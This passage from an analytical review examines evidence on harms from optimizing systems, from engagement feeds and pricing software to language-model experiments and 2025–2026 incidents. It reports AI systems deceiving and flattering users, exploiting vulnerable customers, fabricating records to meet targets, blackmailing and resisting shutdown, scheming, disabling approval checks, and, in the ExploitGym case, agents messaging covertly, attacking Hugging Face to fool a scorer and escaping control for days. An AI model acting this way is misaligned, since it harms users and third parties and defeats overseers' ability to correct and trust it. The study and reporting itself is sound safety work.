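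### How far the evidence supports the proxy argument

If engagement ranking harms users by optimizing a proxy, engagement should rise while something people care about gets worse. Milli and colleagues' finding about political tweets fits this prediction well, although the same users slightly preferred the algorithm's choices overall. The evidence of lasting harm to users is much weaker. Neither Gauthier and colleagues nor Stray and colleagues found an effect on well-being, and the anger that Piccardi and colleagues measured soon passed.

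Comparing an engagement-based feed with a chronological one is also a poor test of the theory. In the earlier example of videos that trade accuracy for appeal, optimization helps viewers up to a point and hurts them beyond it. A feed could be well past that point and still be better than a chronological feed, which has its own faults, such as showing more untrustworthy content on Facebook. A more informative test would shift a feed's weights slightly away from engagement and measure whether its users are better off. The experiments with alternative rankers come closest to this. Their benefits were mainly to relations between political groups, and users' own experiences became slightly worse.

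*Rewarding Engagement and Personalization in Popularity-Based Rankings Amplifies Extremism and Polarization* (2025) provides more direct evidence that rewarding engagement can be the cause. In a controlled experiment, personalization and a reward for engagement together increased polarization and the consumption of extreme content. On real platforms, the effects of the engagement objective are mixed with those of moderation rules, commercial decisions and perhaps the owner's politics. A company could isolate them by randomly varying only the weight on engagement for a large group of users over several years, and could regularly ask those users whether they were glad of the time they had spent.

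## Laboratory tests of general models given goals and tools

Researchers can run cleaner experiments on a language model than on a commercial feed. They can change only the model's reward, instructions or tools, then compare its behavior with the original's. The two versions have about the same knowledge, so any difference comes from the new goal or the new power to act. Most of these tests use invented users, files and companies, which makes them inexpensive and safe, but they can't show how often the same thing would happen in real use.

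### Training a chatbot on its users' approval

An early experiment of this kind trained a broad model on a narrow proxy. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Williams, Carroll and colleagues tested what would happen if a company trained its chatbot on users' thumbs up and thumbs down instead of paid reviewers' ratings. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that already had safety training, and had other language models play the users. After each round of conversations, they trained the model on the simulated users' ratings and used the updated model in the next round.

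Within a few rounds, the model was pleasing its users in harmful ways:

- It encouraged people who said they were tempted by drugs or violence.
- When a booking failed, it claimed that it had succeeded, or tried to talk the user out of the trip.
- When users were unsure whether to try something harmful, it left out the drawbacks.
- It agreed strongly with users' political opinions, however extreme.

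At first, every simulated user rewarded this behaviour, which isn't realistic. In the therapy-like setting, Williams and colleagues therefore divided the users into two groups. A minority, whom the model's input described as gullible or too dependent on the chatbot, rewarded encouragement. The rest, described as independent, rewarded sound advice. Even when the minority was only 2% of users, the model learned to encourage them while giving everyone else sound advice. When shown two conversations that differed only in the user's described character, it gave a harmful answer in just one. The effect remained when the descriptions didn't mention gullibility.

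Some arithmetic shows why it matters that the model could tell users apart. Suppose that a share $h$ of users give extra approval $g$ for a harmful reply, while everyone else's approval falls by $c$. A system that treats everyone alike gains from the harmful reply only if

$$hg > (1-h)\,c$$

When $h$ is 2%, $g$ has to be more than 49 times as large as $c$. A system that recognizes the susceptible users gains whenever $g$ is above zero. A system that uses a single ranking score for all users still has to meet the first condition. Personalized feeds can avoid it, as the recommender in Kasirzadeh and Evans's simulation did. But that recommender had to identify each user by trial and error and could only choose among existing news sources. A language model can pick up the same information from one remark and write a reply to suit that user.

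Harm that affects so few users is also hard to find. After training with 2% susceptible users, the model scored the same as the original on standard tests for flattery and toxic language. Williams and colleagues tried mixing ordinary safety examples into the training, but this did little even when those examples made up three quarters of the data. Using another model to filter out harmful conversations worked better in some settings. In the booking setting, though, the chatbot stopped lying about failed bookings and learned to steer people away from booking at all. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) warns that training models to be truthful can similarly reward deception that is harder to detect.

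The experiment used simulated users, and Williams and colleagues accept that some of them behaved unrealistically. They argue that the results matter as long as a small minority of real people would reward harmful replies, which seems plausible. But the model received a note about each user's character, which a real chatbot would have to infer from the conversation or from its memory of earlier ones.

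#### Sales, votes and long messages

Later studies measured success in other ways. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two small models to write product pitches, campaign statements and social media posts. A simulated audience of 20 people chose between two versions of each message, and training reinforced the winner. In the version of training shown below, the models also learned to predict the audience's comments.

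| Share of messages with the problem | Qwen, before and after training | Llama, before and after training |
|---|---|---|
| Misrepresentation in product pitches | 0.9% → 1.3% | 2.3% → 2.6% |
| Populist rhetoric in campaign statements | 26.7% → 29.9% | 23.0% → 25.0% |
| Disinformation in campaign statements | 5.7% → 7.2% | 5.1% → 6.4% |
| Disinformation in social media posts | 1.7% → 4.8% | 7.8% → 5.5% |
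| Encouragement of harmful behaviour in posts | 1.6% → 1.9% | 1.0% → 1.4% |

El and Zou's most striking figure, a 188.6% rise in disinformation, is an increase from 1.7% to 4.8% of Qwen's posts. Llama's posts became more accurate. Most of the other changes are small, but nearly all are for the worse, even though the instructions told the models to stay truthful. The training was based on the audience's choice, which, like watch time, does not measure accuracy. It made the messages more effective with real people, who preferred the trained Llama's product pitches in 56% of 925 comparisons.

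*Optimizing Sparse Outcomes Through Dense Behavioral Signals via Value-Guided Preference Distillation* (2026) tested a measure closer to the kind a feed uses. In simulated dialogues, rewarding a chatbot only for the length of users' messages made the users ruminate and become more distressed. People who ruminate presumably write a lot, so a company that used this measure could mistake their distress for engagement.

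### Bad habits that spread

A language model that learns to cheat at one task may start to misbehave elsewhere. Williams and colleagues found that harmful behaviour learned in one version of a setting carried over to other versions, and often to different settings. Betley and colleagues, cited by El and Zou, found that models trained on a narrow set of unsafe examples became harmful or deceptive on other subjects. Anthropic reported in November 2025 that cheating on training tasks had spread to other kinds of misbehaviour.

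The size of the effect seems to vary widely. Models in an earlier study by Denison and colleagues went from flattery to tampering with their own reward, but Williams and colleagues note that this was very rare and followed a carefully designed series of training tasks. Their own models' unchanged scores on standard tests suggest that the spread had limits, or that the tests missed it.

Narrow systems have little room for this kind of spread. Kasirzadeh and Evans's recommender used its polarizing strategy on new users, but it couldn't falsify records because it could only choose a news source. A pricing program that has learned to keep prices high can only set prices. A language model has learned from text about many kinds of people and situations, so training may reinforce something as general as "do whatever earns approval", which the model can then apply almost anywhere. This explanation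 is speculative, but if it is right, testing a recommender on its own task may be enough, while a chatbot needs much wider testing even after narrow training.

### A sales goal the customer can't see

A company can also give a model a goal without training, by adding a sentence to its instructions. Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested this in *The Customer Never Sees the Goal* with 15 models acting as customer assistants. They first asked each model 20 times which of two options it would recommend, and kept only the questions on which it clearly preferred one. They then instructed it to get the customer to choose the other. For example, an airline's assistant normally advised a customer to take a $420 refund. When its goal was to promote a $150 voucher, it told a customer who was short of money that this was a reason to take the voucher.

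The nine open models pushed the less favoured option in 13.9% of replies when they had no goal and in 54.1% when they had one. Among commercial models given a goal, the rate was 86.5–91.4% for Google's Gemini models, 66.9% for GPT-4.1-mini and 31.3% for GPT-5.4-mini. It was at most 2.1% for GPT-6.1-sol, however the goal was worded.

To see if the assistants exploited vulnerable customers in particular, Jiang and colleagues paired each vulnerable customer with one who said the opposite, such as that money was not an issue. Let $e$ be the share of replies that use the customer's situation as a reason to accept the company's option. The measure of targeting is

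$$\tau = (e_{\text{goal, vulnerable}} - e_{\text{no goal, vulnerable}}) - (e_{\text{goal, control}} - e_{\text{no goal, control}})$$

A positive $\tau$ means the goal increases exploitation more for vulnerable customers than for others. In the open models, $\tau$ was 6.7 percentage points for customers in distress and 10.4 for those short of money, compared with 19.4 and 21.6 in the newest Gemini model. The open models did not target people who had nobody to talk to, and they exploited customers with little knowledge slightly less than knowledgeable ones. For customers short of money, GPT-5.4-mini's $\tau$ was negative, and it advised one such customer against buying an extra it was told to sell.

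These models had no training on the sales task, so they must have drawn on what they had already learned about people and persuasion. The harmful goal came entirely from the company. The study used single replies to invented customers and did not measure whether anyone would follow the advice. Two of the newer GPT models avoided targeting, which shows that it is not an inevitable result of giving a broad model a goal.

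### Performance targets

*A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2025) gave models simulated company files and software, a set of rules, and a performance target that was hard to meet honestly. In one scenario, an agent recruiting for a clinical trial had to invite 50 eligible patients, but only 30 of the 55 on file met the medical criteria. One model claimed that the other 25 patients' laboratory results were data errors and overwrote them with invented values.

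Each of the 40 scenarios came in two versions. One required the agent to meet the target, and the other only described meeting it as desirable. Four language models judged whether an agent had deliberately broken the rules. The table gives the results for five of the 12 models.

| Model | Violations when the target was desirable | Violations when the prompt demanded it |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0% | 0% |
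| GPT-5.5 | 25.0% | 17.5% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 27.5% | 45.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 45.0% | 42.5% |
| Grok 4.20 | 56.4% | 69.2% |

Some models broke the rules more often when the target was demanded, but several broke them about as often without a demand. With about 40 runs in each cell, a difference of a few points could easily be chance. Nobody asked the agents to commit fraud, so unlike the sales assistants, they came up with the harmful step themselves. Both versions included a target, so the study can't show how the agents would have behaved without one. Li and colleagues also warn against reading the rates as estimates of how often agents misbehave at work, because they designed the scenarios to put targets and rules in conflict.

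### Long-term goals and threats of replacement

*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) describes a 2025 experiment in which Anthropic gave Claude 4 access to fictional emails. The emails showed that a supervisor planned to shut Claude down at 5 p.m. and was having an affair. Claude threatened to expose the affair unless the supervisor cancelled the shutdown.

Critics call such scenarios contrived, and this one does place a threat right next to a means of preventing it. The episode also doesn't show whether the model's goal or the threat mattered more. *SchemeArena* (Ruan, Nair and colleagues, 2026) varied the two separately across 400 scenarios. Each gave an agent an ordinary task that it could complete honestly. Some versions added a long-term goal, such as making an organization so dependent on the agent that it would stay in use. Others added pressure, such as a warning that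 people would replace the agent if it failed. The researchers counted how often agents schemed, or secretly pursued a goal at odds with their task.

With neither a long-term goal nor pressure, 22% to 32% of runs counted as scheming, depending on the model. Pressure alone raised this by only 2 to 8.5 percentage points. A long-term goal alone raised it to 81% for Qwen3-8B, 79% for Qwen3-32B, 76% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 74% for OpenAI's o1. Adding pressure to the goal made little further difference.

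The absolute rates deserve little trust. Ruan and colleagues kept a scenario only if at least one model had schemed in it, and they used a language model to classify the runs. Judged against human annotations, the classifier had 83% accuracy and 83% precision (the share of runs it flagged that were scheming), and it missed no real case. These figures are possible together only if it flagged every run in that sample, including the roughly one in six that the annotators had cleared. It also treated pursuit of the long-term goal as a sign of misalignment, so adding such a goal gave it more to flag.

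The contrast between goals and threats is probably more reliable, since the scenarios and the judge were the same in both conditions. It suggests that these models, which are now fairly old, had little drive for self-preservation that a threat could trigger. But they often pursued a questionable goal when their instructions gave them one so, as with the sales assistants, the first thing to examine is who writes the instructions.

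### Resistance to being switched off

Thorstad also reviews an experiment by Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues (2026) that more directly tests one instrumental goal, staying switched on. They asked 13 models to solve a list of mathematics problems, using a command to fetch each new one. Partway through, the model received a message that its next use of the command would shut it down. A model counted as resisting if it still answered later problems. The three most capable models, OpenAI's o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4, resisted in 88–95% of runs.

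An instruction to allow shutdown reduced resistance to 0% for GPT-5 and 2% for o3, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Grok 4's rate fell to 67% when the model was told to accept shutdown even if this interrupted its work, and to 2% when it was told that shutdown took priority over everything else.

Thorstad doubts that we can learn much about catastrophic risk from these results. They come from one task in which resisting harmed nobody, and the resistance that persisted after the first instruction came mostly from one model. He also cites a follow-up in which a Google DeepMind team told three leading models exactly how to shut themselves down, and the resistance disappeared. It also disappeared when the team explained that the models were being shut down so that they could be wiped and replaced with a more capable system.

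The last result is hard to explain if the models were trying to survive, because news of their replacement should have made them resist more. They more likely took solving the remaining problems to be their main instruction. It still matters that a model can put an unfinished task ahead of a plain request to stop, because an operator in an emergency may not have time to find the right wording.

### What tools change

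Tools can change a model's behaviour even when nobody gives it a new goal. In *Tool Specifications Matter*, Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026) sent the same harmful requests to Llama 3.1-8B-Instruct set up as a plain chatbot and as an agent with tools. The model refused 58% of the requests as a chatbot and 3% as an agent.

To find the cause, they measured an internal signal that normally accompanies refusal. In the chatbot, a random harmful request had a 0.93 chance of producing a stronger signal than a random harmless one, where 0.5 would be no better than guessing. Telling the model that it was an agent made almost no difference, and instructions on using tools lowered the figure to 0.89. Adding descriptions of the tools, in the structured format that software uses, lowered it to 0.74. When the researchers rewrote the same descriptions as plain text, the figure rose back to 0.89. They found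 the same pattern in two other small models.

A possible explanation is that training had taught the models to respond to structured descriptions by taking action. If so, much of the lost safety came from a quirk of training rather than a new aim. That would make the problem easier to fix, but it would also mean that how a model responds to harmful requests as a chatbot is a poor guide to how it will behave as an agent.

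In *The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents*, Yu, Carroll and Bentley (2026) tested two models on harmless requests that conflicted with a rule. The models worked for a simulated bank that limited each transfer to $1,000 and prohibited splitting larger sums. In one example, one model refused to transfer $2,000 when it could only write text, but sent two payments of $1,000 when it had a transfer tool.

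| Type of request | Llama 3.1 with tools | Mistral 7B with tools |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 63% | 0% |
| Ambiguous, such as an "internal correction" | 85% | 76% |
| Requiring arithmetic | 82% | 57% |
| Claiming special authority | 44% | 26% |
| Describing an emergency | 12% | 18% |

Each percentage is the share of runs in which the model broke the rules or tried to. In text-only conversations, Llama never gave advice that violated the rules, while Mistral did so in up to 18% of cases for some types of request. The comparison with text-only conversations is inexact because a model without a transfer tool can't make a forbidden transfer. It shows a gap between a model's advice and its actions, but some violations may be plain mistakes by fairly weak models. The low rates for emergencies are also evidence against the idea that tools make models break rules whenever the stakes seem high.

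### GPT-6 Astra in security tests

Much more capable models can also misbehave when they have tools. In September 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, reported on a pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. According to Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*, Astra attempted supply-chain attacks on simulated maintainers of open-source software. Such attacks tamper with software that other people rely on.

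The test ran with OpenAI's filters for dangerous cyber requests switched off, so it doesn't show what an ordinary customer would encounter. AISI had also disabled such filters in earlier tests with live internet access. Out-Law's *UK security body confirms ‘unprompted’ cyber attacks by AI agents* reports that AISI identified 19 unsanctioned actions by agents in those tests. The software developer Simon Willison found the earlier attacks "entirely unsurprising" under those conditions. The missing filters help explain why nothing stopped an attack, but they don't explain why an agent chose a target that nobody had given it.

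In another simulation that Socket describes, Astra received 34 serious flags across 54,218 tasks, compared with 73 for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra's flagged actions included bypassing a safeguard on working software and turning off the requirement that each action be approved. Astra also received more flags than Sol for searching for login credentials, so a model can misbehave less often overall while getting worse in one respect.

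### Separating breadth from agency

None of these experiments varies breadth and agency independently. Jiang et al. and Ruan et al. give a goal to a model that is already broad, and Pan et al. and Yu et al. give such a model tools. The comparisons between models don't isolate the effect of breadth either, because Astra and Sol, or a large and a small Qwen, differ in capability and training as well as in what they know. The experiments support the claim that agency makes a broad model more dangerous, but they don't show how much less dangerous the same goal would be in a narrow system.

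An experiment that could show this would need at least four systems. Two would be broad language models, and two would know only one domain, such as airline bookings. One system of each kind would simply answer customers' questions, while the other would have the goal of selling vouchers. All four would need to be equally good at answering questions about bookings, so that differences in capability didn't affect the comparison. If $Y$ is the share of conversations in which a system exploits a customer, the extra danger of combining the two properties is

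$$I = (Y_{\text{broad, goal}} - Y_{\text{broad, no goal}}) - (Y_{\text{narrow, goal}} - Y_{\text{narrow, no goal}})$$

If the goal raised exploitation from 2% to 30% in the broad system and from 1% to 10% in the narrow one, $I$ would be 19 percentage points, and most of the harm would depend on the combination of breadth and the goal. If $I$ were close to zero, the goal would be about equally harmful in both systems, and restricting what a system knows would do little to protect customers. Repeating the test with and without tools would separate the effect of having a goal from the effect of being able to act on it.

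The narrow systems would be the hardest to build, because a model needs a lot of general text to learn to hold a conversation, and that text also teaches it about people's fears and weaknesses. An easier version of the experiment could use one model throughout and restrict what it sees. In one condition it would read the customer's whole message, and in the other only a form with the flight, the fare and the options. If targeting disappeared in the second condition, this would show that it depends on access to personal details, but not whether it also depends on broad knowledge of how to exploit them.

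## Recorded harms from systems in use

Records of crimes, accidents and lawsuits can show, for particular cases, who supplied the harmful goal, how the harm came about, how far it spread, who noticed it and who could stop it, which are the five questions of a hazard profile. These cases are not controlled experiments, because nobody outside the laboratory holds a system's knowledge fixed while changing its goal.

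### Fraud, influence and extortion

AI companies publish threat reports about customers they have caught using their models for crime or espionage. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2025) describes a large extortion operation, a North Korean scheme to get jobs by fraud, and a criminal with only basic coding skills who sold AI-generated ransomware. In each case a person decided to commit the crime, and Claude supplied skills that the person lacked or would have had to pay for.

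Earlier in 2025 Anthropic had described an influence-for-hire business. Its operator ran more than a hundred fake social media accounts and used Claude to decide which posts each account should like, share or comment on. The accounts interacted with many real users, but Anthropic said none of the content went viral. Unlike the researchers in the persuasion trials, a propagandist has to get people's attention first, and a persuasive model may not help much with that.

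Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations the company stopped between December 2025 and August 2026. They include surveillance systems for identifying dissidents and a network of fake dating apps designed to defraud users. The operators ranged from politically motivated individuals to commercial spyware vendors and suspected state groups.

### From advising attackers to doing the work

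The clearest turning point in these reports is an espionage campaign by a group that Anthropic calls GTG-1002. Anthropic noticed suspicious activity in mid-September 2025 and published its account in November as *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign*. According to *Anthropic Disrupts First Documented Case of Large-Scale AI-Orchestrated Cyberattack*, a summary by the law firm Paul, Weiss, the group was sponsored by the Chinese state and tricked Claude into treating the attack as defensive testing for a security firm. The group tried to break into about 30 organizations, including technology companies, banks and government agencies, and Claude carried out 80–90% of the operation by itself.

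That percentage describes the amount of work. People chose the targets and approved the main steps, which may have been the more important part. Anthropic also reported that only a few of the intrusions succeeded and that Claude sometimes claimed to have found passwords that didn't work, so someone had to check its results.

In the formula for a rational agent, the group supplied $U$ and Claude chose most of the actions. This weakens one of the limits described earlier, that a human attacker can direct only so many systems at once. An attacker who makes a few decisions per target can pursue many more targets than one who has to type every command.

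By September 2026, Anthropic had reported the same method among every class of attacker it had investigated. One group, which it links to Russian intelligence, targeted more than 20 organizations, mostly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe. When security products began to detect the group's malware, the group's AI agents rewrote it until it was no longer detected. In another case, criminals broke into a software company and stole data belonging to about 200 of its customers. They then collected login tokens for more than 40 organizations in about 34 hours, with AI agents doing nearly all the work.

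Anthropic argues that such campaigns would have required many skilled people a year earlier. Researchers test claims like this in uplift trials, which compare results with and without AI, but nobody ran the same campaigns without AI. The speed of the attacks is better documented than Claude's contribution to it.

A company can stop misuse of a model it hosts by closing the attacker's account, but this doesn't always end the operation. Some of the criminals in the 2026 report stole their victims' access keys for AI services and used one victim's key for about three weeks to attack other organizations. Attackers can also download ready-made software for running AI agents against targets, which no single company can withdraw.

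Eurasia Review's *The AI Agent That Reads Your Data May Belong To Someone Else* reports the security firm GreyNoise's figures on one campaign. AI-directed attackers compromised at least 440 installations of a print-management program, belonging to 395 organizations in 48 countries. They took control of one American high school's network within seven minutes of first gaining access, but did not gain that level of control at most of the other victims.

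### A harmful update with no malicious user

On April 25, 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT. The new version flattered people. It also validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). OpenAI began withdrawing it three days later. At the time, 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

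In the explanation Willison quotes, OpenAI said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". It later added that it had trained the update partly on a new signal from users' thumbs up and thumbs down, the kind of signal that had caused Williams and colleagues' model to behave badly. OpenAI had also tried the update on a small group of real users, who seemed to like it, as we would expect if the measure was at fault.

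The operator therefore set the harmful goal without meaning any harm, and the case is more like that of a feed than that of espionage. The flattery affected a huge number of people at once because they all used the same model. Users noticed within days and complained publicly, but only because it was so obvious. Cheng and colleagues' tests of widely used chatbots suggest that milder flattery can remain in deployed systems for a long time.

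Nobody knows how many people quarrelled with a relative or stopped a treatment because of those three days. OpenAI could end the episode quickly because it hosted the model itself and had kept the previous version.

### The flash crash of 2010

Narrow optimizers were causing problems long before chatbots. On the afternoon of May 6, 2010, US share indexes that were already down about 4% for the day fell another 5–6% in minutes, then recovered almost as fast. The US market regulators, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission and the Securities and Exchange Commission, published their explanation that September in *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010*.

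An investment company wanted to protect itself against falling prices by selling 75,000 futures contracts worth about $4.1 billion. It used a program that aimed to sell 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, without regard to price or time. Volume was a proxy for how many contracts the market could absorb. It was a bad proxy on the afternoon of the sale because high-frequency trading firms, whose programs buy and sell within fractions of a second, were passing the same contracts back and forth. In one 14-second period, these firms traded more than 27,000 contracts but bought only about 200 more than they sold.

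If 10,000 contracts changed hands in one minute, the program would sell 900 in the next. If the trading firms then doubled the volume to 20,000 by trading with each other, the program would sell 1,800, even though nobody new wanted to buy. The program finished the actual sale in about 20 minutes. An earlier sale of similar size, in which the company also considered price and time, took more than five hours.

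An automatic five-second pause on the futures exchange gave buyers time to return, but by then the disorder had spread to individual shares. More than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities took place at prices at least 60% away from those of a few minutes earlier, and the exchanges cancelled them.

The selling program was an optimizer only in a loose sense, because it followed a fixed rule and learned nothing. Its part in the crash is also disputed. In 2015, US authorities charged a British trader, Navinder Sarao, with misleading other traders by placing large orders he meant to cancel. They argued that his orders had contributed to the crash, and he later pleaded guilty to fraud and to this kind of deception. He does not appear in the 2010 findings. If the authorities were right, part of the goal did come from a person with bad intentions, and the programs made his deception more effective.

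### Pricing software at German petrol stations

High petrol prices are much harder to notice than the flash crash, which was over within an hour and which everyone in the market saw. German petrol stations have to report every price change to a government database, and pricing software for them became widely available in 2017. In *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, first released in 2020, Assad, Clark, Ershov and Xu used the database to study what happened next.

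The researchers had no list of the stations that bought the software, so they looked for stations that suddenly began to change prices more often, by different amounts and in quicker response to rivals. A station that adopts the software may differ from its neighbours in other ways, such as having a better manager, so they also used adoption by other stations of the same brand to predict whether a given station would adopt it.

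In the 2020 version, adopting the software raised profit margins by about 9% on average. Margins did not rise at stations with no local competitor. Where two stations competed, margins stayed about the same if only one of them adopted the software, and rose by 28% if both did. A 28% rise would add a little over 2 cents to a margin of 8 cents a litre. The increase began about a year after both stations had adopted the software.

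If the software had only helped stations manage their business better, those without competitors should have gained too. The pattern looks more like weaker competition, and the delay is what we would expect if the programs needed time to learn. But the researchers couldn't see how the programs worked, so they can't tell from their data whether prices stayed high because of threatened retaliation or because of the kind of statistical mistake discussed earlier.

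The station owners wanted profit, which is legal, and a great many drivers each lost a small amount. Drivers can't recognize the loss at the pump because they can't see what the fair price would be. Economists found it only because Germany collects every fuel price. An owner could switch the pricing software off but has no reason to, and competition law may not apply.

### Platforms before juries and regulators

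In March 2026 a Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube negligent in a case brought by a young woman who had used Instagram and YouTube since childhood. It awarded her $6 million, half of it in punitive damages, and both companies said they would appeal. The same week, a New Mexico jury ordered Meta to pay $375 million for misleading the public about how safe its platforms were for children. That case concerned sexual exploitation as much as compulsive use.

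In February 2026, the European Commission reached a preliminary finding that TikTok's addictive design breaks the EU's Digital Services Act. It pointed to endless scrolling, videos that start by themselves, notifications and highly personalized recommendations. TikTok rejected the finding. A preliminary finding lets a company respond or change its service before the Commission decides whether to fine it up to 6% of its worldwide annual revenue.

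These cases give the proxy argument some support, because jurors who heard both sides concluded that products built to hold attention had hurt someone. But a jury decides whether a company's conduct was a substantial cause of one person's injuries, while the field experiments on feeds measured average well-being and found no effect. Both could be right if the harm falls mainly on a small number of young or vulnerable users. The experiments could have missed such harm because they mostly studied adults over a few months.

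Neither the verdict nor the Commission's finding separates the effects of the ranking algorithm from those of other features. Designers chose to include endless scrolling and notifications, which would keep some people on an app even if it showed posts in chronological order. The cases also took years to decide. Parents and researchers had long suspected harm, but the companies held most of the data.

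### The attack on Hugging Face

The largest recorded incident involving general agents began with a July 2026 test in which OpenAI gave tens of thousands of agents exercises from ExploitGym. Each exercise requires an agent to break into a piece of software through one specified flaw and retrieve a piece of data called a flag. The agents were supposed to work in isolation. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, describes what three outside researchers learned during six days at OpenAI from the records of about 1,300 agents.

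Many of the agents had impossible tasks. ExploitGym estimates that about 30–40% of the target programs can't be broken into through the specified flaw. While looking for a way to cheat, agents found that they could leave messages for each other in a shared store of software packages. Over the next five days, about 1,200 agents used it to send more than 70,000 messages and files.

Within hours the agents had worked out how to calculate the flags without breaking into anything. However, they had read the research paper on ExploitGym and believed that a scorer would check their records to see how they had obtained each flag. OpenAI was not running such a check, and according to METR the agents could have got full marks by submitting the flags they already had. Instead they set up joint projects to fool or tamper with the scorer. They targeted Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and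 data, to look for clues about how the scorer worked. One agent found working Hugging Face passwords exposed online, others found ways further into the company's systems, and by the afternoon of July 11 about 700 agents had joined the attack.

The agents recognized that this was unethical and outside their task, but they went ahead because they thought it would help the group's research and because they were inclined to help their peers. At least 20% of them showed an interest in falsifying their own records, and about 7% succeeded on a small scale. Whenever they explained their reasons, the aim was to deceive the automated scorer rather than people.

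#### Goals, knowledge and control

OpenAI gave the agents the goal of passing the test, and the agents devised the harmful means. This resembles how agents in Li and colleagues' simulated companies invented data to meet a target, but here the victim was real. The agents' behaviour here also fits the idea of instrumental goals in one respect, because they collected passwords and computer access that would be useful for many purposes.

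The agents showed less interest in self-preservation. Some volunteered for experiments likely to ruin their own chances of passing, because the results would help the others. METR notes that developers had trained the agents to collaborate in some settings, which may explain this behavior.

The agents' breadth seems to have mattered too. They could read a scientific paper, guess what a company like Hugging Face might store, and divide the work among hundreds of agents. A program that knew only how to exploit one kind of software flaw could have done little of this. But the case has no comparison group, so it doesn't show how far narrower agents with the same goal would have got.

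People lost control of the agents for several days. The agents had already used the package store to exchange messages in June, and an outage on July 4 led OpenAI to investigate. OpenAI wiped the store on July 6 and approved a restart the next day, but by July 8 the agents were communicating again. A large share of the agents stopped early on July 12, for reasons METR couldn't determine, and Hugging Face locked out the rest on July 13. Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’* reports that, by OpenAI's account, agents then broke further into OpenAI's own systems, where the company detected suspicious activity only on July 19. The computer scientist Stuart Russell describes this as a significant loss of control, which seems fair, though it was temporary, unlike the permanent loss Carlsmith fears.

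About 95% of the agents involved ran on a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release. The others ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a public model, with its filters for dangerous cyber requests switched off. METR thinks the filters would probably have blocked many of the agents' actions.

### Other agents that left their tests

Anthropic disclosed in July 2026 that its models had broken into three organizations during tests. iAfrica's *India Says AI Agents From Multiple Providers Accessed Personal and Confidential Data* notes that the models used basic techniques such as trying weak passwords, and that none of the organizations had noticed. Anadolu Agency reported that Anthropic had set up the tests incorrectly. The 19 unsanctioned actions reported by the UK AI Security Institute, mentioned earlier, came from 122 test runs.

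More cases followed, and most of them came to light because a developer reported them:

- In September, OpenAI apologized to Australia after its agents had entered four government websites. One was a Medicare statistics portal, where, according to The Hacker News' *OpenAI Agent Bypassed Australian Medicare Portal Controls to Access Non-Public Files* (2026), an agent reached non-public files but apparently no patient records.
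- On October 15, India's cybersecurity agency, CERT-In, announced that several AI developers had told it their agents had read personal and confidential records at Indian organizations. As Aryan reports in *AI agents accessed Indian systems, sensitive data without consent*, not one of those organizations had detected the access. A senior official told The Indian Express, for *IT, finance firms among targets of rogue Anthropic, OpenAI agents*, that the agents belonged to OpenAI and Anthropic and that the damage was fairly limited.
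- The next day, Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*, reported further cases involving financial, medical and government data. OpenAI rated two of them "critical" but had taken months to discover or disclose them.
- On November 18, OpenAI disclosed that an agent had written scripts to copy outgoing email secretly to an unauthorized recipient. It never ran them. Hindustan Times quotes OpenAI's tentative explanation, which is that the behaviour may have come from training models to resist malicious instructions hidden in what they read. If so, a safety measure caused the problem.

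In the Indian cases, the agents mostly used passwords and permissions that someone had left exposed. CERT-In says AI finds such ordinary mistakes faster and more thoroughly than human attackers do. The damage an agent can do therefore depends partly on how carefully people have secured their systems.

California sued OpenAI on November 16 over the Hugging Face attack and related incidents. According to KPBS's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026), the state alleges that OpenAI admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, more than it had made public. OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out for a problem that every major laboratory has identified. TheWrap's *California Sues OpenAI Over Alleged AI Cyberattacks, Safety Failures* reports that the state wants financial penalties and changes to the company's practices because it says weak safeguards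 broke consumer protection law and created a public nuisance.

#### When nobody knows who sent the agent

The victim of an intrusion may be unable to tell whether the AI agent responsible strayed from a laboratory or belongs to a criminal. *First Agentic AI Data Breach Reported to Spanish Regulator* (Townsend, September 2026) described an investigation into a case where an AI agent allegedly logged in to a system, found a weakness and used it to reach personal data. In December, the AI search company Perplexity blocked an autonomous agent that was trying to obtain its cloud credentials. *Autonomous AI Hacker Targets Perplexity, Reportedly Breaches Two Other Companies* (The Hacker News, 2026) reported that related attacks had obtained such credentials at two other companies.

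These cases belong with GTG-1002 if a person chose the targets, and with Hugging Face if an agent chose them while pursuing some other task. The victims need the same defences either way, but the difference matters for prevention, because police can look for a criminal in the first case, whereas a laboratory has to secure its own tests in the second.

### Why the number of cases says little

The number of cases that become public depends on more than how dangerous the systems are. Roughly,

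$$\text{reported cases} = N \times h \times d \times r$$

where $N$ is how often people use a kind of system, $h$ is the share of uses that cause harm, $d$ is the share of harmful cases that someone detects, and $r$ is the share of detected cases that someone makes public. If reports double in a year, any of the four could be the reason. Companies ran far more agents in 2026 than in 2025, and after the Hugging Face attack they searched their old records more carefully, so $N$, $d$ and probably $r$ all rose.

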